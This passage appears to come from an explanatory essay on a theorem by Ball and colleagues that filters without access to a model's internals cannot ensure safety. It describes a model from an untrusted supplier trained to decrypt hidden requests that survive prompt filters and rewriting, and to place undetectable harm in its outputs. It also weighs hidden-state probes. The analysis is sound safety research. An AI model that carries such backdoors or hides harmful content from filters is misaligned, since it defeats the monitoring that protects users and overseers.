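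Ball and colleagues admit that the model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that seemed theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than 60 million dollars. This is a reason to be cautious about a model from an untrusted supplier, who could have trained it to decode hidden messages, but it isn't evidence that ordinary models do so.

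A filter could also rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, which might scramble the hidden numbers. Ball and colleagues show that the attack can survive any rewriting that a suitable watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) would survive. Heavier rewriting might stop the attack, but it could also change what an honest user asked for.

Checking the output avoids the theorem about prompt filters when the harm is easy to see, because the answer to the decrypted request is still visibly harmful. Ball and colleagues accept this. Their theorem about output filters covers harm that is hard to judge, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. In the proof, the harm depends on a message locked inside the output, and no efficient filter can detect it, even one that runs for longer than the model.

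Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't ensure safety. This only partly favours hidden-state methods. The model must decrypt an encrypted request before following it, so a probe might detect the request then, but no theorem shows that it would. A probe that reads only the prompt, like those in the Gemini study, could finish before decryption starts. Hidden-state critics also learn from labels that people or classifiers gave to finished outputs. If those labellers couldn't recognise a kind of harm, the critics have no examples to learn it from.
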